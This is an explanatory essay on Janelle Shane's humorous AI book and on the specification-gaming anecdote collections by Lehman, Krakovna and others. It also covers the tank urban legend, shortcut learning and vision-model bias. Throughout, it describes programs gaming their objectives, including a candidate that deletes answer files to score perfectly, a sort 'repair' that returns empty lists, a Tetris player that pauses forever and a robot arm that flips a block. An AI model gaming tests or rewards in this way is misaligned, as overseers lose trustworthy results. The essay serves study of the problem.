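# Funny machine-learning failures: proof that AI is stupid, or a warning about AI that games its goals?

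## Janelle Shane's book and the two readings of its examples

In a common machine-learning exercise, a program has to use simulated robot parts to get from point A to point B. The people who set the exercise expect the program to build legs and walk. Instead, it often stacks the parts into a tall tower, which falls over and lands on point B.

Some people conclude from this that AI is stupid. The program has no concept of walking or its purpose, and a program that lacks such basic concepts will do damage once people trust it with loans or cars. Others conclude that AI can be very good at the wrong thing. The program found an easy way to earn its score, and a more capable program would find more ways that nobody had thought to check for.

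Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, told the tower story in her TED talk *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think* and argued that AI is not smart enough. She made the same case at length in *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), a humorous introduction to AI. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, use many of the same stories as warnings about systems that maximize a badly chosen score.

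### The author and the book

Shane has a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in electrical engineering, according to the Next Big Idea Club's reading guide to *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. AI is a sideline to her day job as a laser scientist, which she described in *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, an interview with the magazine Penumbric. She said that job had included experiments for the space station and a virtual reality arena for mantis shrimp.

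Shane's interest in AI began in 2002, the year she left high school, at a lecture by Eric Goodman of Michigan State University. Goodman talked about algorithms that solved problems in ways nobody had planned. Shane remembered one that had to find the most stable arrangement of the atoms in a molecule. Nobody had told it that two atoms cannot occupy the same place, so it put all of them at a single point. Later she came across computer-generated recipes, and she told Gizmodo in *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* that one of them called for shredded bourbon. Her book includes both bad imitations, like the recipes, and excellent answers to badly posed questions, like the one the algorithm gave the chemists.

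Since 2016 Shane has written a blog, AI Weirdness, whose index lists 852 posts. Much of the blog covers her experiments with neural networks, programs built from many small units that each do simple arithmetic and pass the result on through adjustable connections. She gives a network a list of ordinary things and publishes the new items it generates. The reviewer for Physics World (2020) picked out a paint colour, "Stanky Bean", and an ice-cream flavour, "Necrostar with Chocolate Person".

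Voracious, an imprint of Little, Brown, published the book in November 2019. Its title comes from one of these experiments. On the radio programme Science Friday, in *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), Shane explained that she had given a network a collection of pickup lines to imitate. The network started with no information about English and learned which letters tend to follow which. It never learned the puns and innuendo, but produced lines that she called "sweet, direct, uncomprehending". Her editor chose her favourite, "You look like a thing and I love you", for the cover.

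### How a machine learns

Shane uses "AI" to mean machine learning, and she says so early because people also use the term for film robots and for chat services in which a human types the answers. She mainly contrasts machine learning with ordinary software, which she calls rules-based. A programmer writing rules-based software has to know every step of the solution and write it down. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a goal and the program finds its own rules by trial and error.

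Shane's worked example is the knock-knock joke. A rules-based program would have a template with slots for a name and a punchline, and lists of words to fill them, so every joke would follow from rules Shane had written. To train a network instead, she gave it a file of existing jokes. Its first guess was a string of random characters. The training procedure compared the guess with the real jokes and adjusted the network slightly to make the next guess a little closer. After one round, the network had learned that the letter k and the space were likely characters. Then it learned that "ck" often follows the letter o, and within minutes it was opening every joke with "Knock Knock" and "Who's There?". For a while it ended nearly all of them with the punchline of a joke about a cow with no lips. Eventually it produced one decent pun that was not in the file, on the name Alec. Shane credited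 luck, since the file was far too small to teach a program English.

This is learning from examples, where the goal is to match the data. The method isn't specific to jokes. Shane used it with other files to generate new bird species (the "Yucatan Jungle-Duck") and a recipe for "Basic Clam Frosting".

Other systems learn from a reward and need no examples of good performance. An agent, meaning a program that acts in some environment such as a video game, makes a move, and a rule determines whether it gets points. That rule is the reward function, which an essay in Nautilus (*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*) describes as the specification of which acts and states produce reward. The agent's early moves are close to random. Over many rounds, training makes the moves that led to points more likely and the rest less likely, until the agent reliably achieves whatever the function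 rewards. Researchers call this reinforcement learning. It suits games like chess, where people can list the legal moves but cannot write down a formula for the best one, and where a program can play millions of practice games against itself.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare an evolutionary algorithm to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. The computer holds a population of candidate designs, tests each one, and scores it with a fixed formula called the fitness function. It copies the high scorers, makes small random changes to the copies, sometimes mixes two parents, and tests the new generation. For a walking robot, an obvious fitness function is the distance the robot covers before it falls. The algorithm then breeds from the designs that went farthest, because some of their offspring may go farther still.

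### What the designer wants and what the machine maximises

In all three methods, somebody has to turn an intended goal into a stated objective. The intended goal is what the designer or user wants done, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The stated objective is the measure used in training. R(x) is the score that measure gives a candidate x, and U(x) is how well x serves the intended goal. Training searches for an x with a high R and never computes U. If the candidates with the highest R also have a high U, the designer gets what she wanted. Otherwise, she will notice the problem only if she checks the result.

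*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, describes an experiment in which an agent controlling a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting and placing the block, which is fairly hard, the agent flipped it over. This raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the stated objective but misses the intended goal.

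The same gap can appear when a system learns from examples, though it is easier to overlook there. Shane once gave a network a list of paint colours and got back "Turdly" and "Sindis Poop". She told her TED audience that she thought she had asked for nice paint names, but had actually asked for letter combinations like those on the list, which the network supplied.

### The five principles

Shane opens the book with five "principles of AI weirdness", which Outlook Business reprinted in an extract from the introduction. In paraphrase:

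1. AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough, and the fear that it is too smart is misplaced.
2. Its brainpower is roughly that of a worm.
3. It does not really understand the problem that people want it to solve.
4. It will nevertheless do exactly what they tell it to do, or come as close as it can.
5. It will get there by the path of least resistance.

The comparison with a worm, the lack of understanding and the warning about insufficient intelligence are all claims about weakness. Systems could outgrow that weakness, which would make the claims out of date. But the points about literal obedience and taking the easiest route describe what optimisation does with a target, and they don't depend on the optimiser being weak.

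Safety researchers say almost the same thing as Shane on these two points, at times in nearly the same words. Krakovna and colleagues write that specification gaming shows how good algorithms are at doing "exactly what we tell them to do". Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often easier for evolution than performing the task. Shane had drawn the same lesson from their collection in her blog post *When algorithms surprise us* (2018), where she wrote that machine learning will probably find an easier route to a solution if one exists.

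Shane and Krakovna's group disagree about the cause. An AI "isn't smart enough to understand the contents of what you're asking for", Shane told Gizmodo, and so it may solve the wrong problem. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification and say explicitly that the learning algorithm worked as it should. They also expect the problem to get worse as systems become more capable. If Shane is right, a system that understood the request should do better.

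One of Shane's own stories fits awkwardly with her explanation. *Learning to hack like a faulty AI* (2019) describes how she entered an April 2019 contest for home-made robots that had to cross a stretch of carpet, and asked herself what an AI would do. Her team built a tower out of cable wrap, pipe cleaners and popsicle sticks, topped it with cartoon eyeballs, and programmed motors to lower it onto the finish line. It was a joke, at an event where jokes were presumably welcome, so it proves little about how anyone behaves when the stakes are real. But everyone on the team knew what a race is. A builder who understands the task can still make a robot that falls over the line, if the rules allow it and the builder has some reason to prefer the easy way.

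### Fears in 2019, and the book's reception

In 2019, safety researchers were mostly worried about later systems than the ones Shane was writing about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* a month before Shane's book came out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) introduced it as an account of the "civilization-scale problem" of aligning machine intelligence with human goals. Alignment here means the degree to which a system pursues what its designers or users intend. Russell feared that people would build very capable machines, give them objectives that leave out something important, and then be unable to correct them. In the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell*, he said that if the field succeeds in building such systems, people will have to know how to control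 them, and that otherwise "we'll have a catastrophe."

Shane thought machines of that kind were too remote to worry about, and told Science Friday that she sided with the researchers who did not expect to see them "in our lifetimes". But she and Russell made similar points about the systems already in use, and both used YouTube's recommendation algorithm as an example. Russell told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the algorithm's objective was viewing time and that it had reportedly nudged people towards extreme political views because that kept them on the site. Shane gave Gizmodo much the same account, including the point about viewing time. Russell saw the case as an early and mild form of a problem that would get worse as machine learning spread to power grids and warfare, while Shane offered it as another example of a program that does not understand what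 people are asking of it.

Reviewers mostly focused on the reassuring half of the book's message. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, the reviewer called the book "comforting" because Shane had made a convincing case that AI would not take people's jobs in the near future. According to the Next Big Idea Club's guide for readers, Shane's answer to whether AI threatens human civilisation is a resounding "no". The linguist Gretchen McCulloch was more guarded. In an endorsement on Shane's own page for the book, she warned worried readers that it "may not exactly reassure you".

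The review in Physics World contains both readings. It starts from the claim that most of AI's problems arise because algorithms are about as bright as an earthworm. A few paragraphs later, when discussing robots that fall over instead of walking, the reviewer writes that the most serious problem with AIs is "their propensity to behave in ways their creators never intended", ahead of stupidity and forgetfulness. The next example is an algorithm that rejects women's job applications.

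## Where the stories came from and how they spread

The falling tower is much older than Shane's book. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground. He hoped they would evolve limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Over the next two decades, researchers who used evolutionary algorithms accumulated similar stories but mostly told them to each other, in laboratories and conference talks. In March 2018 a large group of them published a collection. Shane and the safety researchers both drew on it heavily, so their examples overlap.

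### A call for anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues trace the idea to a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made more than ten years earlier in the Digital Evolution lab at Michigan State University. The organisers sent a call for stories to the field's mailing lists and offered co-authorship to anyone whose story they accepted. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the accounts are therefore first-hand, including from Sims, who is on the author list.

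Few of these stories had appeared in journals, and Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective for a paper. The surprising result was usually irrelevant to the research question or made it harder to answer. And journal convention is to report only the final, successful experiment. So researchers fixed the bug, ran the experiment again and shared the story in conversation instead of publishing it.

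Shane came across this oral tradition long before the collection existed. The 2002 lecture she described to Penumbric was at Michigan State, and the story she remembered from it, about the atoms piled on a single point, is in the collection. William Punch of Michigan State had worked with a group of physicists on the project behind the story.

Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four categories. The first, "misspecified fitness functions", includes cases in which the researcher's formula rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted, such as Sims's towers and Punch's atoms. Another, "unintended debugging", includes candidates that scored well by exploiting a bug in a simulator or a game, such as a tic-tac-toe player that won by making its opponents' programs crash.

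The other two categories are mostly about successes. One, "exceeded experimenter expectations", includes a six-legged robot for which Antoine Cully's group wanted a large repertoire of gaits, including one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another example, professional designers had told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He evolved several, and somebody built one that stayed in use for nearly twenty years. The other category, "convergence with biology", includes Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that compete for computer time. Ray expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but parasites evolved the first time it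 ran without crashing.

The paper has 27 stories under separate headings, some with more than one anecdote. Eleven are in the first two categories and sixteen in the last two, so most of the collection has little to do with misread goals.

### Evidence of creativity

Lehman and colleagues collected the stories to defend their field. Biologists had often told them that evolution in a computer could teach nothing about living things because "it is only a simulation". Researchers had been answering with these anecdotes for years, and the organisers thought the stories would be more convincing once they were written down and checked with the original scientists. They offered the stories as evidence that evolution is creative in any medium, using "creative" in psychologists' usual sense of both original and effective.

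This is a third reading of the stories, besides Shane's and the safety researchers'. It treats the tower as a solution that nobody had thought of, like the chemical explosion that beetles use to repel predators, rather than as a sign of stupidity or a warning. But the definition fits the elbow-walking robot better than the tower, because falling over is effective only by the stated objective, and Sims changed the experiment to stop it.

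In the paper's paragraph on AI safety, Lehman and colleagues noted that many people in that field worry about "perverse outcomes" from reward functions that look sensible. They offered the first category as further evidence of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will produce, and suggested that people could use digital evolution to improve their intuitions about incentives. They also advised researchers who use evolutionary algorithms to look for ways to exploit their own experiments before the algorithm finds them.

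### Shane's blog post and Krakovna's list

In her post on AI Weirdness, Shane called the paper fascinating and retold ten of its stories, all from the first two categories. She added stories about the network that labelled empty green fields as sheep and a program that learned to play the video game Doom inside its own faulty model of the game. She concluded cheerfully that killing all humans is really hard, so the machine will bake a delicious cake instead if that would also solve the problem and is easier.

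Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind used the paper for a different purpose. On 2 April 2018, in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), she announced a master list of cases that had been scattered across several collections. She meant it as a resource for AI safety research and discussion. It was to include only behaviours that were clearly hacks, not solutions that were merely poor. Anyone could submit a case through a form.

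The list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is a spreadsheet with columns for a description, the original source and the person or paper that pointed out the example. A copy saved in April 2024 has 62 entries. Twelve credit Lehman and colleagues, and two more give the 2018 paper as their original source. All fourteen come from the two categories that Shane used. The list rightly leaves out the elbow-walking robot and the Tierra parasites, which people wouldn't call hacks.

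Different readers can interpret the same case differently. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell two signals apart, but it stopped working if he removed some components that weren't connected to the rest. Lehman and colleagues put the circuit among the solutions that exceeded expectations, while Krakovna's list, which credits a different source for it, classifies it as specification gaming.

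Four entries in Krakovna's list credit Shane as well as Lehman and colleagues. They cover creatures clapping their body parts together to gain energy, falling over, vibrating against the floor, and flipping over on a pole. All four are in Shane's blog post, but so are other examples from the paper for which the list doesn't credit her, such as the crashing tic-tac-toe player. The spreadsheet doesn't explain the difference, and the link beside her name goes to the paper. A reader who finds the tower in both Shane's book and Krakovna's list might count it as two pieces of evidence, but both accounts go back to Sims's experiment.

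### Earlier collections

Stuart Armstrong had posted *Examples of AI's behaving badly* on the forum LessWrong well before the 2018 paper. His examples included a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose, and a football robot rewarded for touching the ball. The robot's builders, David Andre and Astro Teller, had told Stuart Russell about it privately, and Ng and colleagues published the story in a 1999 paper. When the 2018 paper came out, Armstrong shared its collection in *The many ways AIs behave badly*. He stressed that the examples were things existing programs had done, not theories about a future superintelligence.

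The essayist Gwern Branwen kept another collection at the end of the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Ten entries in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list credit Branwen, including the football robot, although Armstrong had it too. The credit column evidently records where Krakovna or a contributor found a story, not necessarily where it first appeared.

In February 2018, Alex Irpan published a blog post on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Krakovna's list credits him with two entries, both of which have a published source. He also passed on three anecdotes from colleagues. In one, a simulated robot hand was supposed to hammer in a nail but threw the hammer at the nail instead. Irpan warned that the anecdotes were "secondhand accounts", though he found them plausible. None of the three is in the 2024 copy of the list.

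Other entries have weaker sources. The story of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the back, comes from a tweet. The story of an algorithm that identified images by where they were stored on a hard drive comes from a comment on Hacker News. The entry on a game-playing agent that made a key reappear includes a warning that this may be a feature of the game and not a bug.

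### The list as popular entertainment

Krakovna's list began with 30 entries and had about 50 by the end of 2019. In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the number at around 60. The newest case in the 2024 copy dates from 2021, and nearly all the others are about games, simulated bodies and robots. The only one about a program that writes English is from 2019. Krakovna's page still offered the submission form in March 2026. A newer format splits each case into the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal.

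Outsiders found the list within months. Simonite (2018) wrote about it for Wired that August. He quoted one of its contributors, Catherine Olsson of Google, who said that today's algorithms "do what you say, not what you meant". In November the weblog kottke.org recommended the spreadsheet under the title *How AI Agents Cheat*. Users of a forum for programmers' horror stories shared their favourite entries in a thread called *A.I. gone wrong*. They quoted one about a skin-cancer classifier that took a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. That entry was no longer on the list by 2024. Krakovna checked whether submissions fitted her definition, and may have decided that this one did not.

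The list is reputed to be larger than it is. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, a reference entry about the list, describes it as having "hundreds of examples", several times the number in the 2024 copy.

### What changed in the retelling

Some changes in the retelling are harmless. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and he scored them on how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. The winners had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. In Shane's blog post, the creature has "a long skinny leg", which it kicks up in "a sort of robot can-can". Her readers will picture an upright dancer, though the real creature landed on its head. The difference doesn't matter much because the creature scores without jumping in both versions.

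The change matters more in the stories about deletion. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, once had to fix a program that sorted numbers, and the test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In Shane's version, an algorithm that was supposed to sort a list "learned to delete the list", and she told Gizmodo much the same. Her version has the algorithm destroying somebody's data, whereas the repaired program only returned an empty list.

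A real deletion did happen in another experiment with evolved repairs. One of the candidate programs erased the files that held the correct answers. Without those files, the test gave every candidate a perfect score, and the sudden change alerted the researchers. Shane wrote that the algorithm found where the answers were and deleted them "so it would get a perfect score". Her wording implies that the program had a plan, but evolution of this kind makes random changes without foresight, and the deletion helped the competing candidates just as much.

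The terms safety researchers use can give the same impression. The first commenter on Krakovna's announcement objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to ignore it. Neither Sims's creatures nor GenProg's repairs required any such knowledge.

Krakovna's group made their own mistake in describing the Lego block experiment. Their 2020 post said the reward was for the height of the red block's bottom face, which suggests that more height earned more reward. A reader asked why the robot arm had not put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, where the face would have been higher still. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed bonus for grasping the block, which the arm received if the bottom face was more than three centimetres up. Flipping the block was enough to get the bonus, and extra height did not increase it. The 2024 copy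 of the list includes the threshold, but DeepMind's own page still had the old wording in July 2026. Popov and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had mentioned the flip only as one of several "unexpected failure cases" they met while designing the reward.

Another story comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier. The network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and the researchers wanted to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions. A year later, according to Branwen, a writer retold this as a story about a network that had gone wrong by itself.

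### The network that learned the weather

The most famous story of this kind probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on half of their photographs, and it classifies the other half perfectly, but when the Army tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Somebody then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks on sunny ones. The network has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

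Branwen looked for the source because the story would have been so useful to safety researchers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already told it, cautioning that it "might or might not be fact". Branwen found many versions but no original. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, in a forest, a desert or a swamp, and there are 100, 200 or several thousand photographs. In some versions the sunny pictures are the ones with the tanks. In others the network has learned the time of day, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

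Jeff Kaufman also searched, and in *Detecting Tanks* he described a set of military images that looked like a possible origin. He ruled them out when he found the story in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which was too early for the images to be the source. The article called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

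The best lead is a 2013 email to Yudkowsky from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in photographs. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had ever checked his explanation.

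Branwen thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank detector for aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their published paper reports no such failure. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, after which the funding went to another group. An earlier report from the project also describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so the network may have had no weather differences to learn from. In Branwen's reconstruction, people repeated Fredkin's objection until it was mistaken for a finding, and nobody from the project was free to publish a correction.

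The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is a guess, since Fredkin was writing half a century later and named no speaker. Some of the project's reports were secret, so a failure could have gone unrecorded. But a real incident would normally leave some trace, such as a name or a date on which the versions agree, and this story has none. Branwen's verdict of "urban legend" is reasonable. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still lists the story as Incident 29, with Branwen's debunking attached as a report.

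Branwen argues that people should stop telling the story, even as a parable. He says it makes neural networks look like toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot, and draws attention to badly collected data when badly chosen objectives are the greater danger. He also considers it unnecessary because there are real cases. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich trained a classifier on photographs of insects in alcohol. His student workers had photographed one species at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but when Dietterich checked which parts of the pictures it used, he found that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

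## Failures of imitation and recognition

Many of the funniest stories in Shane's book are about networks that fail at their task rather than exploit a loophole. For example, a network might write a recipe nobody could cook or report sheep in an empty field. Researchers can explain in some detail why these failures happen.

### Text, one character at a time

Many of Shane's early lists came from char-rnn, a small program that Andrej Karpathy introduced in 2015. *Sports teams designed by neural network* (2017) contains her description of how it works. The program goes through a file a few characters at a time and learns to predict the next one. To generate text, she gives it a single character and has it repeatedly predict the next.

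Simple counting can do a crude version of the same thing. Suppose the training file contains only four paint names: sand, sage, rose and rust. For each letter, the table lists what follows it and how often.

| Current letter | What follows, and how often |
|---|---|
| (start of name) | s 2, r 2 |
| s | a 2, e 1, t 1 |
| r | o 1, u 1 |
| a | n 1, g 1 |
| o | s 1 |
| u | s 1 |
| n | d 1 |
| g | e 1 |
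| e | end of name 2 |
| d | end of name 1 |
| t | end of name 1 |

Dividing a count by its row's total gives a probability. A name starts with r half the time. The letter after r is o half the time, the letter after o is always s, the letter after s is e one time in four, and e always ends the name. The table therefore produces "rose" with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16. The same calculation gives 1/16 for "rust", and also for "ruse" and "rost", which are not in the file. A ruse is a trick and "rost" isn't a word, but the table contains only letters, so it can't be used to distinguish either from a colour.

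Both mistakes happen because the table picks each letter based only on the one before it. After an s, it makes no difference whether the letter before the s was o or u. If the table instead counted what follows each pair of letters, "os" would lead only to e and "us" only to t. "Ruse" and "rost" would disappear, but the table could then only reproduce the four names in the file.

A network with a longer memory needs more text to learn from. Science Friday sent Shane only a couple of hundred of its past topics to imitate. She expected an untrained network to do little more than copy such a short list, so she used one that OpenAI had already trained on a huge amount of text from the internet. Its suggestions for the programme included "vaporize shoes" and "grass to beard ingredients".

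Char-rnn is a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers summarising the text so far and updates them after every character. New characters gradually overwrite the traces of old ones, so the program can get the spelling and layout of a recipe roughly right while losing track of the dish. Shane told Science Friday about recipes that took a pie out of the oven when nobody had put one in, and about cookies that had turned into soup by the last step.

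She published a good example in *Botober 2025* (2025), after training char-rnn on about 800 old jello recipes. The recipe for "One Banana Salad" contains no bananas but includes a cup of "mayonnaise, chopped". In recipes, "chopped" often follows an ingredient and a comma, and the program learned that pattern without any information about which foods a cook can chop.

The network's failure to capture meaning also explains why its pickup lines came out so sweet. Shane told Engadget in *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines* (2017) that many of the lines she had collected were "obscene, or aggressive, or kind of insulting".

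As with the paint colours, Shane got the letter combinations she had asked for. But char-rnn is also a poor imitator by its own stated objective. Real recipes with "banana" in the title nearly always list banana as an ingredient, so a better predictor of the same file would have included it. "Strawberry Cream Disease" is a poor imitation too. It is one of the flavours that Shane and a group of middle-school coders generated from a list of more than 1,600 real ice creams, presumably none of which mentioned a disease.

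Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next, but they predict better. They learn from vastly more text and have a much longer memory, and their output is coherent. Shane told Scientific American, in *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, that this was "almost a shame". She suspected that a pickup line from a current model would be a "depressing remix" of lines from the internet.

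Every October, Shane publishes a list of computer-generated drawing prompts. In 2026 she tried Gemma 3, a language model from Google, and gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list. To get the strange text that made her blog famous, she had to go back to char-rnn, a program from 2015, which she ran on her laptop with 42,000 names of racehorses (AI Weirdness, 2026).

### Sheep, rulers and grass

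Image recognition also has well-known failures. In a post on AI Weirdness (2018), Shane described giving Microsoft's image-labelling service photographs of green, treeless hills. The service tagged them as containing sheep, but she found none when she zoomed in.

She also collected pictures of sheep and goats in odd places, mostly using a different program called NeuralTalk2. It labelled sheep indoors as cats and sheep on leashes as dogs. Sheep painted orange were labelled as flowers, and goats in trees as birds. The programs reported sheep in empty fields and missed them in kitchens, which suggests that they relied on the scenery rather than simply over-reporting sheep. The evidence is loose, since the two kinds of error come largely from different programs and Shane was looking for the most entertaining mistakes. It also doesn't show how often such errors happened.

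Grass is a shortcut here, as the weather was in the tank legend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), the standard account, argues that shortcuts underlie many seemingly unrelated failures of deep learning.

The story about skin cancer and rulers has a much better source than the one about tanks. It comes from a Stanford University group that had trained a network on photographs of skin lesions. In a short commentary in a dermatology journal, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), Akhila Narla and colleagues reported that the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Rulers were more common in their pictures of malignant lesions, presumably because doctors measure the ones that worry them. Science Friday exaggerated the claim in its summary of its programme with Shane, in which the network learns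 that tumours "always have a ruler next to them".

### Why training favours the shortcut

A network might learn to detect grass instead of sheep, even when the sheep is in plain view, because grass can predict the label well. If 500 of 1,000 training photographs contain a sheep, and grass appears in 475 of those and 25 of the others, then the presence or absence of grass matches the label in 950 photographs, or 95%.

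A network that recognised sheep would get all 1,000 right. But grass is a large patch of one colour and texture, whereas sheep vary in size and pose and may be half hidden behind a wall. A network can therefore learn to recognise grass after a few rounds of adjustment but needs many more to recognise sheep.

Once the network has learned to use the grass, it has much less to gain from learning the animal. The usual training penalty for each photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label. An untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so its penalty is 0.693 per photograph. A network that uses only the grass does best by giving 0.95 to the label the grass suggests. Its penalty is then 0.051 on the 95% of photographs where that label is correct and 3.00 on the rest, for an average of 0.199, which is 71% lower than the untrained network's.

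The push towards the animal weakens as well. In the simplest networks, each photograph pushes with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start, the 1,000 photographs push with a total strength of 500. After the network has learned the grass, the 950 ordinary photographs contribute 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions 0.95 each, for a total of 95. That is less than a fifth of the original push, though the network might still learn to recognise the sheep if it trains for long enough. But a large network can also reduce the remaining penalty by memorising the 50 exceptions, which doesn't help it recognise sheep in other photographs.

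Suppose the network learns to detect grass instead of sheep. It will score about 95% on new photographs from the same source, and its builders will probably be satisfied. If they show it 100 photographs of sheep in kitchens and 100 of empty meadows, it will get all 200 wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get about half right.

An average score hides this, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the score on the kind of image the system handles worst. In the example, worst-group accuracy is zero even on the training photographs, because the network misses all 25 sheep that are not on grass.

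Making models larger does not reliably fix the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. They measured how closely a model's rank by size matched its rank by performance, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The match was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, but 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue and 0.05 on a test with several. The size and quality of the training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did. This fits the worked example, in which the fault lies in the choice of photographs.

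A grassy background alone may no longer mislead current models much. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) describes tests on images in which two cues point to different answers. Most preferences varied from model to model, but every model favoured the foreground over the background. If shown a sheep in a kitchen, such a model should at least base its answer on the sheep rather than the kitchen.

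### The giraffe without spots

On 31 July 2023, a giraffe with no spots was born at Brights Zoo in Tennessee. The previous one was probably born in Tokyo in 1972, so image models had almost certainly never trained on a picture of one. In *AI vs a giraffe with no spots*, Shane tested two models that could answer questions about images, MMICL and InstructBLIP, on photographs of the plain brown calf. Both ranked fairly high on the leaderboards of the time.

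Neither reliably detected the missing spots. When Shane asked InstructBLIP whether the giraffe was striped, spotted or plain, the answer was striped. When she put "spotted" first in the question, the answer was spotted, "with a brown and white pattern on its body". She also asked if anything was unusual about the giraffe's coat. One reply correctly described it as plain brown, but she could not reproduce that answer. Another reply was that the giraffe appeared to be wearing a coat.

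Shane called the experiment "entirely unscientific", but as a check she also asked InstructBLIP the same questions about the coat in a photograph of an ordinary baby giraffe, and got the same range of answers. So the one correct reply was probably luck, and the wording of the question seems to have affected the answers more than the coat did.

She suggested three explanations. Models do best on images they have already seen, and pictures of this giraffe were new to the internet. They also learn to give the most likely answer, so their answers leave out anything unusual. And developers show off their best results, while she was looking for the worst.

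### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A test of two models on one giraffe is limited evidence. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They changed one countable detail in images of familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog, a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo or an extra row to a chessboard. Their test, VLMBias, has 1,392 images in seven categories, including flags, optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

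Vo and colleagues first gave five leading models 66 unaltered images to check that they recognised the subjects. All five got every question right. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and for animals with an extra leg it was 2%. Optical illusions raised the overall average, because those questions had two possible answers and the models scored about 51% on them, roughly what guessing would give. Without them, the average is 11%.

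Most of the errors were what someone would guess without looking at the picture. About 76% of all responses matched the usual fact about the subject, such as four legs for a dog. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on grass, but far more dependable. Nearly every dog in the training data has four legs, so recognising the dog is almost always enough to get the count right.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the images, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of stock answers fell from 76% to 35%. They also trained a simple classifier on the internal signals from the part of a model that processes images, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The information was therefore present in the model, although the final answer did not reflect it. Asking the models to double-check made little difference.

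Newer models do much better on this test. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published scores for its own models and its competitors'. In ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 21.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 50.6%. In the later results for *Seed2.0*, GPT-5.4 scored 42.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5%, and the best of ByteDance's own models 80.6%. ByteDance's figures are only roughly comparable with those of Vo and colleagues, who got 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro where ByteDance lists 24.3%, but that difference is too small to explain the improvement.

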